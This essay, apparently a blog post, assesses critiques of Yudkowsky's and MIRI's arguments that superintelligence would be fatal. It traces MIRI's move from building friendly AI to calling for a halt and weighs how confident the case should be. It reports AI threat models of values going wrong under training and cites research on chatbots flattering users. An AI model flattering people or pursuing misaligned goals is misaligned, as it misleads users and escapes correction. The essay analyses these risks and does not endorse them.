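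Self-improvement matters less to the argument than it did. Vaniver, a LessWrong user who posted a link to Collier's review, gave a good reason for this. Twenty years ago, anyone who predicted superhuman AI had to assume an enormous amount of further progress. Today they can assume much less. Self-improvement was supposed to explain how that progress would happen, but ordinary research has since achieved part of it. The book's online supplement says the argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

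Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, wonders whether the book still relies on the old premise, unstated, in the sharp threshold it seems to assume. The supplement says the argument doesn't need such a threshold, though it calls very fast self-improvement "decently likely" and cites that possibility as a reason to act soon.

There is more dispute about why the AI's values would go wrong. Collier says that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. If that is the danger, it hardly matters whether people wrote the original AI or trained it, and the book's chapter on training adds nothing. Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that this was never the argument. As he remembers it, the difficulty was that nobody knew how to specify the right values in the first place.

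I think Harms is mostly right. Yudkowsky did warn in 2008 that values might drift during careless self-improvement. But the smile-loving machine he criticised in 2006 had learned its values from examples, and those values stayed the same while its power grew. So he published a version of today's argument about training years before trained networks dominated AI.

Yudkowsky now expects an AI's values to be further from what people want than he once did. Harms quotes him as saying that the old worry was an AI whose values were almost right, such as one that cared about love, happiness and honour but not about music or freedom. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too crude to come that close. Training might get some values roughly right in familiar situations, but the AI would then pursue them to extremes that nobody wanted.

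Collier draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same technology. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and she finds their misbehaviour easy to understand. For example, she says chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people using the product. A MIRI employee replied in the comments that nobody knows that this is the reason. In a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, choosing answers that a model of human preferences rated highly increased only one of three kinds of flattery, and the models already flattered people a good deal before training by reward began.

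The employee's reply shows how little anybody knows about why models behave as they do, which is a reason to doubt the arguments on both sides. Collier still has a fair complaint that a book using training as evidence of danger should also consider whether learning from human writing could have made AI safer than hand-coded AI. Vaniver thinks such hopes have mostly failed. People were once excited that advanced AI might not need reinforcement learning, but companies now use it to train their best models.

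### From building superintelligence to stopping it

Between 2005 and 2008, Yudkowsky's advice was to build a friendly superintelligence first. Collier's summary of the story he told in those years mistakenly ends with the advice not to build superintelligence at all. The belief that a carelessly built superintelligence would be fatal has lasted since about 2003, but MIRI has changed its mind several times about what to do.

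In 2000 MIRI's founders wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, describes how he gave up this view. Late in 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, to the extent that the design made sense at all, it would have killed everyone. He wrote that for six years he "hadn't been updating". He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed without ever feeling that the risk was real. He concluded that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

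That is already the principle behind a halt, applied to one project. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who did the safety work first would probably be overtaken, because he expected making AI friendly to take longer than building the first powerful AI. A worldwide halt would solve this by making everyone wait, but MIRI did not ask for one until fifteen years later.

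Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested worldwide restrictions on dangerous technologies in 2000, and MIRI's researchers replied that well-designed AI could bring benefits as enormous as the risks. In 2011, MIRI's stated mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series from about the same period, lists options such as forming a team to build friendly AI and looking for ways to confine a dangerous AI.

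From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of alignment, and in 2017 it added more practical engineering research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this newer work had "largely failed". In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed, in what was nominally an April Fool's joke, that humanity should aim only to die with dignity.

Two months later, in item 4 of AGI Ruin, he wrote that people can't "just decide not to build AGI", because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. If the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would build it later. His solution was to align one AI well enough that it could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, though he did not think people were on course to do so.

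Nine months later, Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide moratorium. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because under item 4 restraint would lift the deadline if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. MIRI's later proposals to track chips and ban research are attempts to meet those two conditions. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about whether to ask for a halt, but not about what it would require.

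MIRI's reasons were that it was losing hope in technical research and that the public was more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. It thought that statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had been pivotal, as had a one-sentence warning about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum, which MIRI's chief executive attended, by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

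MIRI called itself more hopeful about agreements only "relatively speaking". It now describes stopping AI development until someone solves alignment as the only reasonable response. In its history of itself, MIRI presents this as the lesson of its failed efforts.

In the comments on the 2024 update, a MIRI staff member wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. If people could safely use AI for some limited but powerful task, the staff member would rather use it to stop others from destroying the world. The demand for a halt therefore rests on the premise that alignment will take too long, which could turn out to be false.

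### The village idiot and Einstein

One of Yudkowsky's early predictions is relevant to how much time people will have. In his 2008 post *My Childhood Role Model*, he objected to the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to the right. Many readers took this to mean that AI would go from ordinary to exceptional human ability almost at once, perhaps within days or weeks.

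One reader suggested that, on a scale of intelligence running from chimpanzee to village idiot to Einstein, GPT-2 (2019) was roughly at the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4 (2023) had passed the village idiot. If distance on that scale also measured time, an AI Einstein should have followed within about a year, but it didn't.

In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". In his defence, he said crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers offered on the subject, presumably the olympiad forecast.

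The percentage is irrelevant, because seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, and researchers can learn a good deal about near-human AI in that time, however long they waited for it to arrive. Saying that AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024 is a better defence, since it shortens the crossing, but even then it took far longer than days or weeks.

Others defended the graph. Some said it was about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's level, which recent AI has not tested. Others suggested that language models cross the human range slowly because they imitate people. The internet has plenty of writing by ordinary people, but a collection of exceptional thinking is much harder to assemble. A different kind of AI might still cross the range quickly, but companies have been building the kind that imitates people, and the forecast was wrong about that kind.

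If AI spends years near human level, people have years to study and use it. The failed prediction should therefore have made Yudkowsky at least slightly more hopeful, unless something else had made him less so. A LessWrong user who welcomed his concession rightly asked how it had changed his opinion about the rest of the problem.

Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that until at least 1999, he expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and probably cause human extinction. The post calls his forecasting record mixed but acknowledges that its choice of examples is biased. He was only about twenty at the time and made the prediction before he changed his mind in 2002, but he has now expected sudden extinction from two different technologies.

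### Two ways a conclusion can outlive its premises

Someone who gives up a premise may keep the conclusion because other, independent arguments support it, or because they never held it for that reason and would have found others whatever happened. These cases look much alike to an outsider, but there are ways to tell them apart.

Someone who invents a new argument just as the old one fails is more open to suspicion than someone who had already published both. The publication dates support Yudkowsky, because his 2006 chapter described both the danger of training an AI on examples and the danger of a flaw that appears too late to correct, and neither depends on writing the AI by hand.

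Yudkowsky once thought that some kind of AI would be safe. In 2001 he published a design for an AI whose makers would deliberately build benevolent goals into it. Trained networks offer no obvious place to build in such goals. By the standards he already held, the shift to trained networks left the problem in place and removed his preferred solution. This helps to explain why he went from wanting to build superintelligence carefully to not wanting anyone to build it.

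It is harder for him to justify keeping the same confidence than keeping the same conclusion. Suppose there are three independent ways for superintelligence to cause a disaster, each with a 50% chance. The overall risk is about 88%. If one of them turns out to be imaginary, the risk falls to 75%, so the conclusion survives with less certainty. If each had a 90% chance, losing one would reduce the risk only from 99.9% to 99%. Somebody can therefore lose an argument and stay almost as sure as before only if each of the others is nearly conclusive alone.

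Kraus finds that Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable since 2022 while AI has changed a great deal, and reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. The remaining arguments don't justify that much confidence, because they depend on how hard alignment is and how much people can learn from weaker systems, and the evidence on both is mixed. I think Collier's charge is largely right about the near-certainty but wrong about the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, which has had independent support from early on.

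A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update made a similar complaint. In 2011 he had thought MIRI was too sure that it could quickly build a friendly AI, and he now thought it was probably too sure that alignment was out of reach. Another commenter pointed out that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was little evidence of whether the problem could be solved. He compared these researchers to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether.

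If researchers made clear progress on alignment and MIRI became more hopeful, that would show that its estimate responds to evidence. One reader warned that apparent progress within a few years could badly damage MIRI's credibility, and the staff member agreed that people should trust MIRI less on other subjects if it proved wrong about alignment. But MIRI might regard the progress as superficial while others thought it was real, so it would help if MIRI said in advance which results would change its mind.

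### Do others agree independently?

MIRI is no longer alone in wanting to halt AI development. Agreement from many people would normally be reassuring, but how reassuring depends on whether they reached the view independently. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance that a halt is necessary, and thinks an expert is twice as likely to favour one if it is necessary as if it isn't. Five experts who reached that view independently should raise the reader's estimate to 91%. If all five had accepted the same argument from the same author, they would count as one expert, and the estimate should rise only to 40%.

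Many people in this debate did start from Yudkowsky's work. Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of him in one way or another. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the writer admitted to knowing the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president. Yudkowsky's ideas also reached students who had never heard of LessWrong. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes his advice to design friendliness in from the start. Russell later wrote one of the best-known books on the danger. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* adds that most people form their view of the risk partly by relying on experts they respect.

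But not everyone who read the same texts reached the same conclusion. Christiano and Collier know Yudkowsky's arguments well and take the danger seriously, yet they reject much of his case. So reading him seems to persuade people that the question is important more reliably than it persuades them of his answer. Shared origins also matter less when people have checked an argument than when they have only trusted it, though people with the same training may miss the same mistake.

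This is why Bengio's support counts for more than most. He spent decades developing neural networks, largely outside the LessWrong community, and became publicly alarmed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. He had surely met the older arguments by then, but he could judge for himself whether they applied to the systems he had helped create. His warnings in turn helped persuade MIRI that a halt was worth asking for.

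Anthony Aguirre's views are less independent of MIRI's. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The institute has worked alongside people around MIRI for years, so their views are unlikely to have developed separately.

Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement, presumably for many different reasons. That variety makes their agreement more informative, but they agreed to less than MIRI wants. The company heads who signed the 2023 warning about extinction went on building more capable AI.

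The commenter who thought MIRI overconfident reached a similar conclusion from different premises, which makes his agreement more useful. He put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, counting the loss of most of the future's value as well as extinction. If alignment succeeded, he still saw about a 50% chance that things would go as badly for other reasons. He thought the combined risk of about 75% was more than enough to justify something like a pause.
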